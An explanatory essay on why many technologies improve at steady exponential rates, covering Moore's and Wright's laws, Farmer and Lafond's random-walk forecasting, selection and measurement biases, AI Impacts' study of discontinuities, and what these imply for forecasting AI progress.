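# Why many technologies improve at steady rates: common causes, human bias and what they imply for AI

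## The question and the rival explanations

Many technologies have become cheaper or better at fairly regular rates for decades. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for much of the past half-century, and the price of solar panels fell by roughly a tenth a year on average. Several measures of what AI systems can do have followed recognisable upward trends since the early 2020s. Steady improvement means a measure of performance or cost changes by a similar percentage each year.

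This regularity is puzzling because the discoveries behind it are few and irregular, and every technology has its own history of particular causes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point out that innovation is generally new and unanticipated, so that forecasting it "might seem to be an oxymoron". Yet when they studied the costs of 53 technologies, they could make useful forecasts from past costs alone. Perhaps many fields share a driver that nobody has measured. Perhaps similar processes run separately in each field, or people pick out and measure the trends that happen to look even. Or the trends may need no special explanation, and people misjudge how even progress should be.

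### Straight lines and logarithmic charts

Most claims about steady progress rest on charts with a logarithmic vertical scale. On this scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from $1 to $10 is as tall as the step from $10 to $100. An ordinary scale shows equal amounts as equal distances, so the step from $10 to $20 is as tall as the step from $90 to $100. A quantity that changes by the same percentage every year therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale and as a curve on an ordinary one.

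Solar panels, for example, cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, according to Max Roser's 2023 Our World in Data article *Learning curves*. At a constant percentage rate, the price would have fallen by about 12% a year. It would have dropped by $77 in the first ten years, from $106 to about $29, and by about one dollar in the last ten, from about $1.40 to $0.38. An ordinary chart would show a plunge followed by an almost flat line, as if progress had stopped. A logarithmic chart would show a straight line, with the two decades looking identical because the price falls by 73% in each. The slope of that line is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost or performance, which here is about −0.13 in natural logarithms.

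The same scale can make progress look more even than it is. On a chart tall enough to show a 280-fold fall in price, a year in which panels cost 20% more than the trend would sit only about 3% of the chart's height above the line. The scale can also make progress look slower. Fortune's *What will tech come up with next* (2014) argues that people have grown too comfortable with the gentle line Gordon Moore got by switching to logarithmic graph paper, and have forgotten the steep curve it replaced.

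Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. In the generalised form of Moore's law, the cost or performance of any technology changes exponentially with time, by a fixed percentage each year. Wright's law, which the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to experience instead. Cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total quantity ever made. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) treat the two laws as competing hypotheses and test them, with four others, on data from 62 technologies.

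Between 1976 and 2019, the world's cumulative solar capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, which is almost 21 doublings. The price fell by about 24% per doubling, calculated from the end points alone. Our World in Data gives 20%, an average over several studies. The law that ties price to time and the law that ties it to cumulative production are hard to tell apart in practice, because they give the same forecasts when cumulative production grows exponentially. A steady exponential fall in price over time therefore doesn't show whether the passing of time or the production of more panels caused it.

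### Speed, smoothness and a constant rate

Discussions of steady progress often fail to distinguish whether progress is fast, whether it is free of jumps, and whether its rate stays the same. A technology can have some of these properties without the others, as the table illustrates with four hypothetical technologies. It lists each one's improvement over ten years in doublings of performance.

| Technology | Doublings gained each year | Total gain | Large jump? | Constant rate? |
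|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 every year | 1,024-fold | No | Yes |
| B | 0.1, then 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 1.9 | 1,024-fold | No | No |
| C | 0.1 for nine years, then 9.1 | 1,024-fold | Yes | No |
| D | 0.1 every year | 2-fold | No | Yes |

A, B and C improve at the same average rate over the decade. Only C has a discontinuity, a single advance equal to many years of progress at the previous rate (here, 91 years). D is as steady as A but much slower. B speeds up gradually, and by the end it is improving nineteen times as fast as at the start. Such a trend can make a forecast badly wrong even though it has no jumps. A forecaster who watched B for five years and extended its average rate would expect a 32-fold gain by the tenth year, but the true gain would be 1,024-fold.

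Firearms progressed much as B did. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum with a strong interest in AI, traces them from early guns that were worse than crossbows through the arquebus and the musket to the rifle. Individual inventions arrived quite suddenly, but overall progress looked roughly continuous and sped up greatly during the industrial revolution. The essay gives powered flight and nuclear weapons as exceptions. Powered flight came abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it and partly because there are few steps between gliding and flying. Nuclear weapons came abruptly for a physical reason, since a chain reaction does not work at all until many breakthroughs are in place.

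*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes Moore's law slowing from a doubling every year to one every 18 months, and then to one every two years. That is a drop in annual growth from 100% to about 41%.

A technology can also jump ahead and start improving at a different rate at the same time. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best description of those three used separate lines for earlier models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the earlier models. The jump and the faster rate are separate findings, and asking only whether AI progress was "smooth"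 would not distinguish them.

Every new AI model is a discrete step. A commenter on the essay *Continuity assumptions* makes this point about the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, and concludes that continuity is a matter of degree. This is a good reason to measure a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, as the definition of a discontinuity does.

### Greenblatt's list of causes

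On 22 December 2021 Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a short post on LessWrong called *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*. LessWrong users call an explanation "gears-level" if it describes a mechanism. Greenblatt counted progress as smooth if its rate was similar from one year to the next, even if the rate drifted up or down over time. He wanted to explain why performance in many areas of machine learning seemed to have risen consistently, when the field had produced few important advances and each should have caused a spike. He called the post exploratory and did not argue for these observations, so others need to check them.

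One of his mechanisms is that a technology may have many parts. If engineers work on an aircraft's engines, wings and software at the same time, faster progress on one part tends to offset slower progress on another, so the whole aircraft improves steadily. Greenblatt doubted how well this fits AI, whose basic designs are fairly uniform. But he noted that training a model also depends on hardware, efficient code and many adjustable settings.

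Many small discoveries could also produce steady improvement, even if they all concerned a single component, as long as a similar number turned up each year. A reader who found this the most convincing explanation on the list added two reasons why improvement would be steady. More effort means more independent attempts, which makes the yearly total less variable. Large discoveries also tend to come early in a field's life, because people are looking for them and there are many ways to stumble on them.

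Another possible explanation was accumulated knowledge. If a field advances as its members learn, and people learn at stable rates, progress could be steady even in a field with bottlenecks. Greenblatt thought mathematics might be such a field. He considered this explanation very difficult to test. He then suggested that progress may be steady in so many areas because they share some unknown variable, or that people may be wrong to expect it to be less steady.

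### Two opposite biases

Greenblatt suggests that people are biased to expect uneven progress, so steady progress surprises them when it shouldn't. A decade earlier, in *Why are certain trends so precisely exponential?*, the LessWrong user orthonormal (2011) had reacted this way to a logarithmic chart of United States economic output since the Civil War. Output had grown by about 3.5% a year through wars, new taxes and the rise of whole industries, though orthonormal would have expected the rate to vary. Similarly, joelbkr, who works on measuring AI progress, says in *Straight lines on graphs* that most people distrust the regularity of AI trends at first and accept it only after trend lines have repeatedly predicted better than their own guesses.

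People may also find smooth trends because they expect them and look for them. The most popular reply to orthonormal warned against collecting only positive examples and asked how many trends are not precisely exponential. Another reader plotted the yearly growth rates, which showed booms and slumps instead of steady growth. Gwern, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, objects that history contains long periods of stagnation and even regression, and that drawing a line through a few points from overlapping chronologies is "just cherry-picking". An essay on Edge's *Moore's Law* page proposes retiring the law as an analogy, describing it as a conjecture that has become the standard model for putting complex progress into a simple formula.

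The same person could make both errors, underrating how steady progress is when guessing about the future and overrating it when looking at a chart that a colleague chose because it was striking.

### Four explanations

A common latent factor is an unmeasured variable that influences the pace of improvement in many technologies at once. Greenblatt's unknown variable is one example. The accumulated knowledge he describes is another only if many fields draw on the same stock of it, rather than chemists and chip designers each building up their own. If a common factor strengthened in some years and weakened in others, technologies should run ahead of or behind their own trends in the same years, a pattern called co-movement. However, a common factor makes progress steady only if the factor is itself steady, and its steadiness would then need explaining too.

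Common form means that separate technologies behave alike because similar processes operate in each, without a shared cause. For example, two casinos on different continents both have fairly steady yearly revenue because each takes a great many bets, but a bad year for one doesn't predict a bad year for the other. Greenblatt's explanations based on many parts and many small discoveries both work this way. So does the account in *The real cost of sequencing*, which treats the long exponential trends of the computer industry as a series of overlapping S-curves, each from a separate innovation that starts slowly, takes off and levels out. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews evidence that technologies improve exponentially but at different rates, and mentions the conjecture that features of each technology, such as the complexity of the interactions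 between its components, set its rate. Different rates fit common form well, but they are also compatible with a latent factor, which might affect some technologies more strongly than others.

Selection and measurement can make progress look steadier than it was, through the choice of cases or of metric. Many articles about exponential progress discuss solar panels, but few discuss coal, which Farmer and Lafond note costs about the same as it did in 1890, after adjusting for inflation. Researchers can also unintentionally make progress look smoother. Greenblatt argued in a companion post, *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, that teams tend to stop improving a result once it beats the existing record. His example was batch normalisation, an important technique for training neural networks. The paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate on ImageNet, a standard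 test of image recognition, only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

The choice of measure matters especially for AI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two popular charts of the same systems over the same period. An index that combines many tests rises in a shallow straight line, while the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a human, curves steeply upwards. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* goes further and argues that slopes and bends in such charts carry no real information unless the scores have natural units, which most lack.

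Human bias is a different kind of explanation from the other three. A mistaken expectation of uneven progress can explain why a steady trend surprises people, but it cannot explain the trend itself. A preference for smooth trends can help explain why a steady-looking chart exists, because it can affect what people choose to chart and how they measure it.

All four explanations can be true together. Progress in chips may be the sum of thousands of small advances and draw on knowledge that other industries also use. Chips may also be discussed so often because their progress has been unusually steady, and readers may still be more surprised by that steadiness than they should be. It matters how much of the regularity each explanation accounts for, because they have different implications for forecasting AI.

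If a latent factor common to many fields also governs AI, AI should develop more smoothly than its few famous breakthroughs suggest, as Greenblatt himself inferred. Whatever slowed the other fields could also slow AI. Under the common-form explanation, the forecast depends on conditions inside AI research, chiefly on whether modest contributions continue to produce gains one by one or start to do so only once many of them are in place together, as happened with nuclear weapons. If selection and measurement explain most of the apparent steadiness, the best-known AI charts deserve less confidence than their straight lines suggest. If people underrate steadiness, forecasters should rely on trend lines more than feels natural, at least for trends that weren't chosen because they were straight.

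## How steady technological improvement has been

Hindcasting tests how steady a trend is by using only the data available at some past date to forecast what came next. This is a harder test than fitting a line to the data afterward. Nagy and colleagues used it to compare Moore's law, Wright's law and four others.

The 62 technologies ranged from industrial chemicals and computer hardware to energy equipment and beer. Each had between 10 and 39 consecutive years of data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For each of a series of past years, the researchers fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year.

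| Law | What cost depends on | Forecasting performance |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Nearly as good, slightly worse far ahead |
| Goddard | The current year's production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse far ahead |
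| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Good fit to past data, poor forecasts |

Nordhaus's law did so badly that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. The other five laws were surprisingly similar in accuracy. Based on their fitted error curves, a typical forecast from any of them missed by a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and nearly 3 twenty years ahead. The choice of technology affected the error about ten times as much as the choice of law. Beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

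### Why Moore's and Wright's laws nearly tied

Devendra Sahal had worked out in 1979 why the two laws can fit the same data. Suppose cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

cumulative production = A × e^(gt)

Here t is time, and A and B are constants. The second equation gives time in terms of production: t = (1/g) × ln(cumulative production / A). Putting this into the first equation removes time altogether:

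cost = B × (cumulative production / A)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g, whether or not production has any effect on cost.

Nagy and colleagues measured the exponent directly for each technology and found it close to m/g in nearly every case. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the check on 51 technologies with a different statistical method. In their solar data, cost fell at a rate of 0.121 a year and cumulative production grew at 0.318, so m/g is 0.38. The measured exponent was also 0.38, which means cost fell 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. The match is looser where production grew erratically. For wind turbines, m/g is 0.11 and the measured exponent is 0.07.

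An exponent can be very misleading. Milk's measured exponent of 2.6 means that cost would fall by 83% with each doubling of all the milk ever produced, and dairy farmers are unlikely to learn that fast. The exponent is large because it comes from dividing one slow trend by an even slower one. Milk's cost fell by about 2% a year while its cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year.

Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when yearly production doesn't, because one bad year barely changes the total. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. If production grows by about 10% a year on average, cumulative production is only about 22% as volatile as yearly production. In their data on primary aluminium, the volatility was 0.04 for cumulative production and 0.26 for yearly production. Wright's law can clearly outperform Moore's law only when cumulative production grows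 unevenly, which seldom happens.

The two laws make different predictions when production changes suddenly. If solar production began to grow much faster, Wright's law would predict that prices would fall faster too, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to test this, but the Second World War provided some. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Lafond and colleagues found that growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the falling cost of military products. This suggests that increasing production does reduce costs.

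### A random walk with drift

Real costs wander around any exponential trend. Farmer and Lafond described this wandering with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this equation, y(t) is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift and n(t) is a random shock. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. Each year starts from where the previous year ended, so the model assumes that costs don't tend to return to their old trend after a bad year. That assumption needs a separate test.

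The model also predicts how wrong its own forecasts should be. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m years of changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second comes from misjudging the drift, which causes larger errors the further ahead the forecast goes. The typical error twenty years ahead is about ten times the yearly volatility with five years of past data, and under six times with 33 years.

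Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 technologies, each using five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. A good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. To match the errors, they had to assume that 63% of each year's shock recurred the next year. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only 25%, so some of the extra error may have another source, such as slow changes in a technology's underlying rate of improvement.

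A constant drift seems a good approximation over one or two decades, but is less certain beyond that. Forecasts improved when the researchers used more past data, up to 16 years, roughly as they should if old data remain relevant. But in forecasts more than 11 years ahead, costs tended to fall slightly less than predicted, though data at that range are limited. Some technologies also had clear breaks in their trends.

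### From milk to DNA sequencing

Technologies that fit the same model improve at very different speeds. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates, which are based mostly on costs and sometimes on prices. A negative drift means the cost is falling.

| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Volatility | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 | −57% | 10 months |
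| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 | −10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 | +14% | Doubles in 5 years |

Transistors at this rate become about 150 times cheaper over a decade, and milk becomes about 18% cheaper. Nuclear electricity became more expensive. The researchers left it and 12 other technologies out of their forecasting tests because none of them had clearly improved. Of the 53 that remained, 48 improved at a rate of 0.12 or less, so most resemble milk or solar modules more than transistors. The five faster ones were transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

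Measures of performance show a similar spread. Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, cite measured rates from 3.1% to 65% a year, each roughly constant over time. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* estimates an even wider range across 1,757 fields, from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for managing client-server networks. The researchers calculated these rates from how central each field's patents are in the patent citation network, a method that earlier work had tested on 30 technologies with measured rates. The top estimate is more than three times the fastest rate that Benson and Magee cite, so it deserves less trust than the figures in the middle.

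### How long a trend takes to look steady

Solar modules have one of the best-known steady trends, yet their price often rises. Their improvement rate is 0.10 and their volatility is 0.15, so a shock larger than two-thirds of a standard deviation in the wrong direction outweighs a year's progress, which should happen in about one year in four.

Over longer periods the trend outweighs the noise, because drift adds up in proportion to time, while independent shocks partly cancel and their typical sum grows only with the square root of time. After 34 years, the expected fall in the logarithm of cost is 34 × 0.10 = 3.4, which is a 30-fold fall in cost. The accumulated noise is typically 0.15 × √34 = 0.87, or a factor of 2.4 either way.

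| Years | Expected fall (log) | Typical noise (log) | Fall divided by noise | Chance that cost is higher than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 34 | 3.40 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 0.005% |

Prices therefore look erratic from one year to the next but steady over 34 years. If shocks carry over from year to year as strongly as they appeared to in the hindcasts, the last ratio falls from 3.9 to about 2.8, but the trend still dominates.

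Even when a technology seems to have improved steadily for a long time, its future price is still quite uncertain. Farmer and Lafond used their model to forecast solar prices from 2013, when a module cost $0.82 per watt. Their figures imply a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.20. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013. The same calculation gives about 45 cents for 2019. Our World in Data reports 38 cents for that year, well within the expected error, although the two price series are not exactly comparable.

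### Faster technologies are also noisier

If every technology had the same volatility, progress would look very different from one field to the next. With a volatility of 0.10, for example, transistors would follow an almost perfect line, while milk would take 25 years for its expected improvement to equal its typical accumulated noise. In the data, faster technologies have larger shocks. Across the 53 improving technologies, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

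volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

This line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility (R² = 0.87). It gives a volatility of about 0.035 for a technology improving at 0.02 a year and 0.40 for one improving at 0.50. The faster technology improves 25 times as quickly but is only about 11 times as volatile.

The fit is less impressive than its R² suggests, because the five very fast technologies strongly influence it. Fitting the logarithms of both quantities, which reduces that influence, gave an R² of 0.73. Leaving out technologies without a clear trend also removes those whose noise is large compared with their drift. Individual technologies can lie far from the line. Transistors, the most famous example of steady progress, have a volatility of 0.24 where the line predicts 0.40. At that volatility, their cost should rise in only about one year in fifty. Solar modules are noisier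 than the line predicts.

Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance, but suggested that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. In the logarithmic fit, volatility rises with the improvement rate to the power 0.72. The power would be 0.5 if fast technologies took more independent steps of the same size each year, because of the square-root rule, and 1 if they took the same number of steps but each step was larger. The estimate lies between the two, so fast technologies may take steps that are both more frequent and larger.

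### Trends that bend or move in steps

Over much longer periods, the rate of improvement can change. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 computing devices, including mechanical calculators and modern microprocessors, with calculation by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used, and that improvement became much faster around the Second World War. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2% a year, and by an average of 30% to 35% a year over the twentieth century as a whole. Growth after the war must therefore have exceeded 50% a year, so the century's average does not match the rate in either period.

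Nordhaus also changed how he measured performance at about the time of the break. He mainly used addition speed for machines before about 1944 and broader measures of computing speed for later ones. This change may make the date and size of the break less certain, but it could hardly explain such a large gap in growth.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) found acceleration in data storage and transmission as well as computing speed. The researchers studied the best performance achieved to date on six measures, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. They fitted curves that could grow more slowly than an exponential, at the same pace or faster. All six measures grew faster, with shortening doubling times. But the data were not enough to tell whether the rate had risen gradually or switched once from a slower exponential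 to a faster one. The difference matters for forecasts because the gradually accelerating curve they fitted reaches infinity at a finite date. Real performance cannot, so such a trend would have to break down. Farmer and Lafond concluded that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over about 50 years or less.

Outside computing, *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) describes a faster-than-exponential trend in small arms over some 800 years. This evidence is weaker because the researchers used the historical data to decide how their measure should combine the weapons' attributes. A simpler measure, the projectile's kinetic energy, showed no such trend. The fall in solar prices, by contrast, probably slowed. Farmer and Lafond's figures show a 2,330-fold fall between 1956 and 2013, after adjusting for inflation, but a rate of only about 0.10 a year since 1980. This implies a rate of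 about 0.19 before 1980. The gap is about twice what random shocks would typically produce, although the earlier rate rests on a single price from 1956.

Progress can also be uneven from one year to the next. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components to track 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, they measured the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and counted a gain of more than 26% over the previous record as a substantial advance. Runs of consecutive years with substantial advances lasted only one year in 77.8% of cases. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, an average of 79.3% of the total improvement came in the first year.

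These numbers rule out every specification improving by a similar amount each year, but they are compatible with a random walk. If each year independently had a 22% chance of a substantial advance, about 78% of runs of such years would last only one year. Choosing windows that begin with a large gain also makes the first year look important. M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast advances across 204 capabilities, and found that data on competing manufacturers and the mix of products did not improve on forecasts made from past advances alone.

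### What needs explaining

Researchers in this field still rely heavily on models of past trends. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of such work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford. More recent work there examines how technologies spread. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their use grew along very similar S-curves. Its forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when made decades ahead for technologies at only 5% of their eventual use.

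That finding is about the use of technologies, but it suggests when Moore's and Wright's laws should give different forecasts of cost. Once a technology's use levels off, its cumulative production can no longer grow exponentially. Wright's law then predicts that cost will fall more slowly, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling at the same rate. The institute, INET Oxford, has announced a programme to collect data on the spread and performance of technologies, with a focus on clean energy and AI.

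Over a few decades, the cost of an improving technology tends to drift down at its own rate, with larger yearly fluctuations in technologies that improve faster. Milk and DNA sequencing both follow this pattern, although DNA sequencing improves about 40 times as fast. A good explanation of the pattern has to allow for these different rates, and also for years in which costs rise, specifications that improve in steps, and rates that change over a century.

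## How the choice of technologies and measures can make progress look steady

Researchers can study only the trends that somebody recorded. If the records favour steady trends, technological progress will look more even than it is. The case for this suspicion has three premises:

1. Cost and performance data exist mainly for technologies that survived.
2. Analysts tend to choose measures that behave well.
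3. Charts make irregularities look smaller.

All three are partly true. Leaving out failures mainly makes technology seem to improve faster than it does. The choice of measure has more effect on how steady progress looks, since the same event can appear as a jump of thousands of years' worth of progress on one measure and no jump on another.

### Missing technologies

Farmer and Lafond chose technologies mainly because data were available. They then dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs had not clearly fallen over their full records. These were nuclear electricity, crude oil, motor gasoline, onshore gas pipelines, gas-turbine power, Brazilian ethanol, US corn, refined cane sugar, gas ranges, magnesium and three industrial chemicals.

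Most of the 13 had slow improvement rather than erratic costs. Their median improvement rate was 0.01 a year, compared with 0.07 for the 53 that passed, while the median volatility was 0.07 in both groups. However, very erratic costs were more common among the 13, five of which had a volatility of at least 0.14, compared with eight of the 53.

The test favours steady trends, because it compares a technology's rate of improvement with the noise in its data and the length of its record. Carbon black improved by only about 1% a year but passed because its cost barely fluctuated. Brazilian ethanol improved by about 5% a year and failed, though it would probably have passed with another decade of similar data. A 40-year series for primary magnesium passed, but a 19-year series for the same metal showed no improvement and failed.

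All 13 of these technologies reached the market and lasted long enough to leave a record, but many others didn't. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, Nordhaus warns that "History is written only about the victors". He argues that technologies that fail in the market never enter the data, so laws based on the survivors can't show which of today's young energy technologies will last.

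Suppose 100 technologies have no tendency to improve, and the cost of each has a yearly volatility of 0.15. After 20 years, the costs of about 15 of them will have at least halved by chance. If only those 15 stayed on the market, a historian would conclude that costs typically fall by about 5% a year, when the true average across all 100 is zero.

Luck of this kind would produce a 30-fold fall in cost over 34 years, like that of solar modules, in only about one technology in 20,000. And over the next 20 years, the costs of the 15 lucky technologies would be as likely to rise as to fall.

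The sample is also narrow because 39 of the 53 technologies that passed are chemicals, or metals that Farmer and Lafond class as chemicals. Their chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so many of the series end just before the oil shock of 1973. The shock raised the cost of the raw materials for plastics and many other chemicals, and might well have broken the trends in those series.

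### A search for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) selected technologies in the opposite way. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that had progressed in jumps, to learn how easy large jumps are to find and when they tend to happen.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the procedure. The researchers gathered about 90 suggestions, partly by offering a reward and partly by searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for historical data on related measures. For each new record, they estimated the previous rate of progress, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how far ahead of schedule the record was:

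size of jump = (progress since the last record ÷ previous yearly rate) − years since the last record

For example, suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years large. They called it robust if they judged that it clearly broke an established trend, rather than landing above a line they had drawn through sparse or messy data.

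Of the 38 trends in the study, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend, or 16% on a logarithmic scale. Most progress therefore came outside these jumps, even though the sample was chosen for its jumps. That remaining progress was not all smooth, since it includes smaller jumps and jumps from unclear trends.

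AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar trends, because it chose cases that seemed likely to contain jumps. The bound is loose partly because AI Impacts covered only part of some trends' histories and may have missed jumps. The 38 trends also overlap. For example, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, counts as a jump in both passenger travel and the delivery of military payloads.

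The method's definition of a jump affects which progress looks steady. If a technology doesn't improve for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, that doesn't count as a jump. Jumps are also easier to find in fields where progress is slow. A ten-year jump requires only a modest fall in the price of milk, but an enormous fall in the cost of transistors.

Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) examined 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged, mostly from the technologies' Wikipedia articles, that 19 had progressed discontinuously, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big, and guessed that a third of the big ones would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust jumps. That would be 8% of the technologies, compared with 32%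 of AI Impacts' trends.

One would expect this gap if AI Impacts' selection had raised its figure, but the 8% depends on a guess. A commenter familiar with the work noted that AI Impacts had investigated eight technologies on Sempere's list and found large robust jumps in three. Sempere also thought that AI Impacts' standard excluded real jumps that were poorly documented, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. A list of important technologies still leaves out most failures.

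### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Nuclear weapons are a common example of sudden progress. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, they increased the energy released per kilogram of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Other reasonable ways of drawing the earlier trend still gave more than 3,000 years.

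The picture is very different for explosive energy per dollar. The table shows AI Impacts' rough estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average including development | $111,000 |

The first atomic bombs were no more cost-effective than conventional explosives. This comparison is biased against the atomic bombs, because the conventional figures cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb. Prices from before the war are also too scarce to establish a trend. But the evidence shows no sign of a jump in cost-effectiveness comparable to the jump in energy per kilogram.

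Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress may be steadier on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. But she notes that one plane could deliver an atomic bomb, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs would need many planes and crews. A measure that included delivery would be closer to what armies care about, and might show a larger jump.

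When AI Impacts sorted the trends in its wider survey by what they measured, it found most of the jumps in single features of products, which gives Grace's suggestion some support.

| What the trend measures | Example | Trends | With a jump of 10+ years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product | Ship size | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| A basic physical quantity | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
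| A product's main performance | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Other | Deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

The groups are small and differ in other ways. Records of the tallest structures, for instance, go back to the pyramids, so there was far more time for jumps to occur. But the choice of measure can matter even within one field. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was a jump of about 2,000 years in the speed of sending a short message. Yet the rate of transmission multiplied by the distance covered, another measure of telecommunications, had no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015.

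An analyst who wanted a smooth chart could therefore often find one, but that doesn't mean analysts usually do this. Farmer and Lafond used whatever cost data they could get, including television prices that weren't adjusted for large improvements in quality. They expected costs to be easier to forecast with better measures, so the poor measures in their data may have made progress look less steady than it was.

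### The best horse and the fastest vehicle

Racehorses improve so slowly that several studies found no recent gain in their speed. Sharman and Wilson (2023), in *Genetic improvement of speed across distance categories in thoroughbred racehorses*, analysed 692,534 performances in British races and found that breeding was still producing faster horses. Their figures imply that sprinters gained about 0.03 miles per hour (mph) a year, of which breeding contributed 60%. This is the average runner's gain, but a chart of the best horse's speed would probably be nearly flat too.

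A chart of the fastest land vehicle looks very different from this one. ASME's *Pushing the Limits of Speed* reports that an electric car reached 39.2 mph in 1898. According to Michigan Public (2024), Craig Breedlove passed 407 mph in 1963, breaking a record that had stood for 16 years, and rival jet cars reached 413 and then 434 mph in 1964. A forecast of travel speeds based on horses could have been badly wrong even if it predicted the speed of horses correctly.

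The rules for land speed records nearly kept jet cars out of the data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* notes that Breedlove's record was unofficial at first, partly because his jet engine didn't drive the wheels. In December 1964 the two governing bodies agreed to recognise any vehicle that ran on wheels. No wheel-driven car has held the absolute record since, so a chart that followed the old rule would have missed the shift away from wheel-driven cars.

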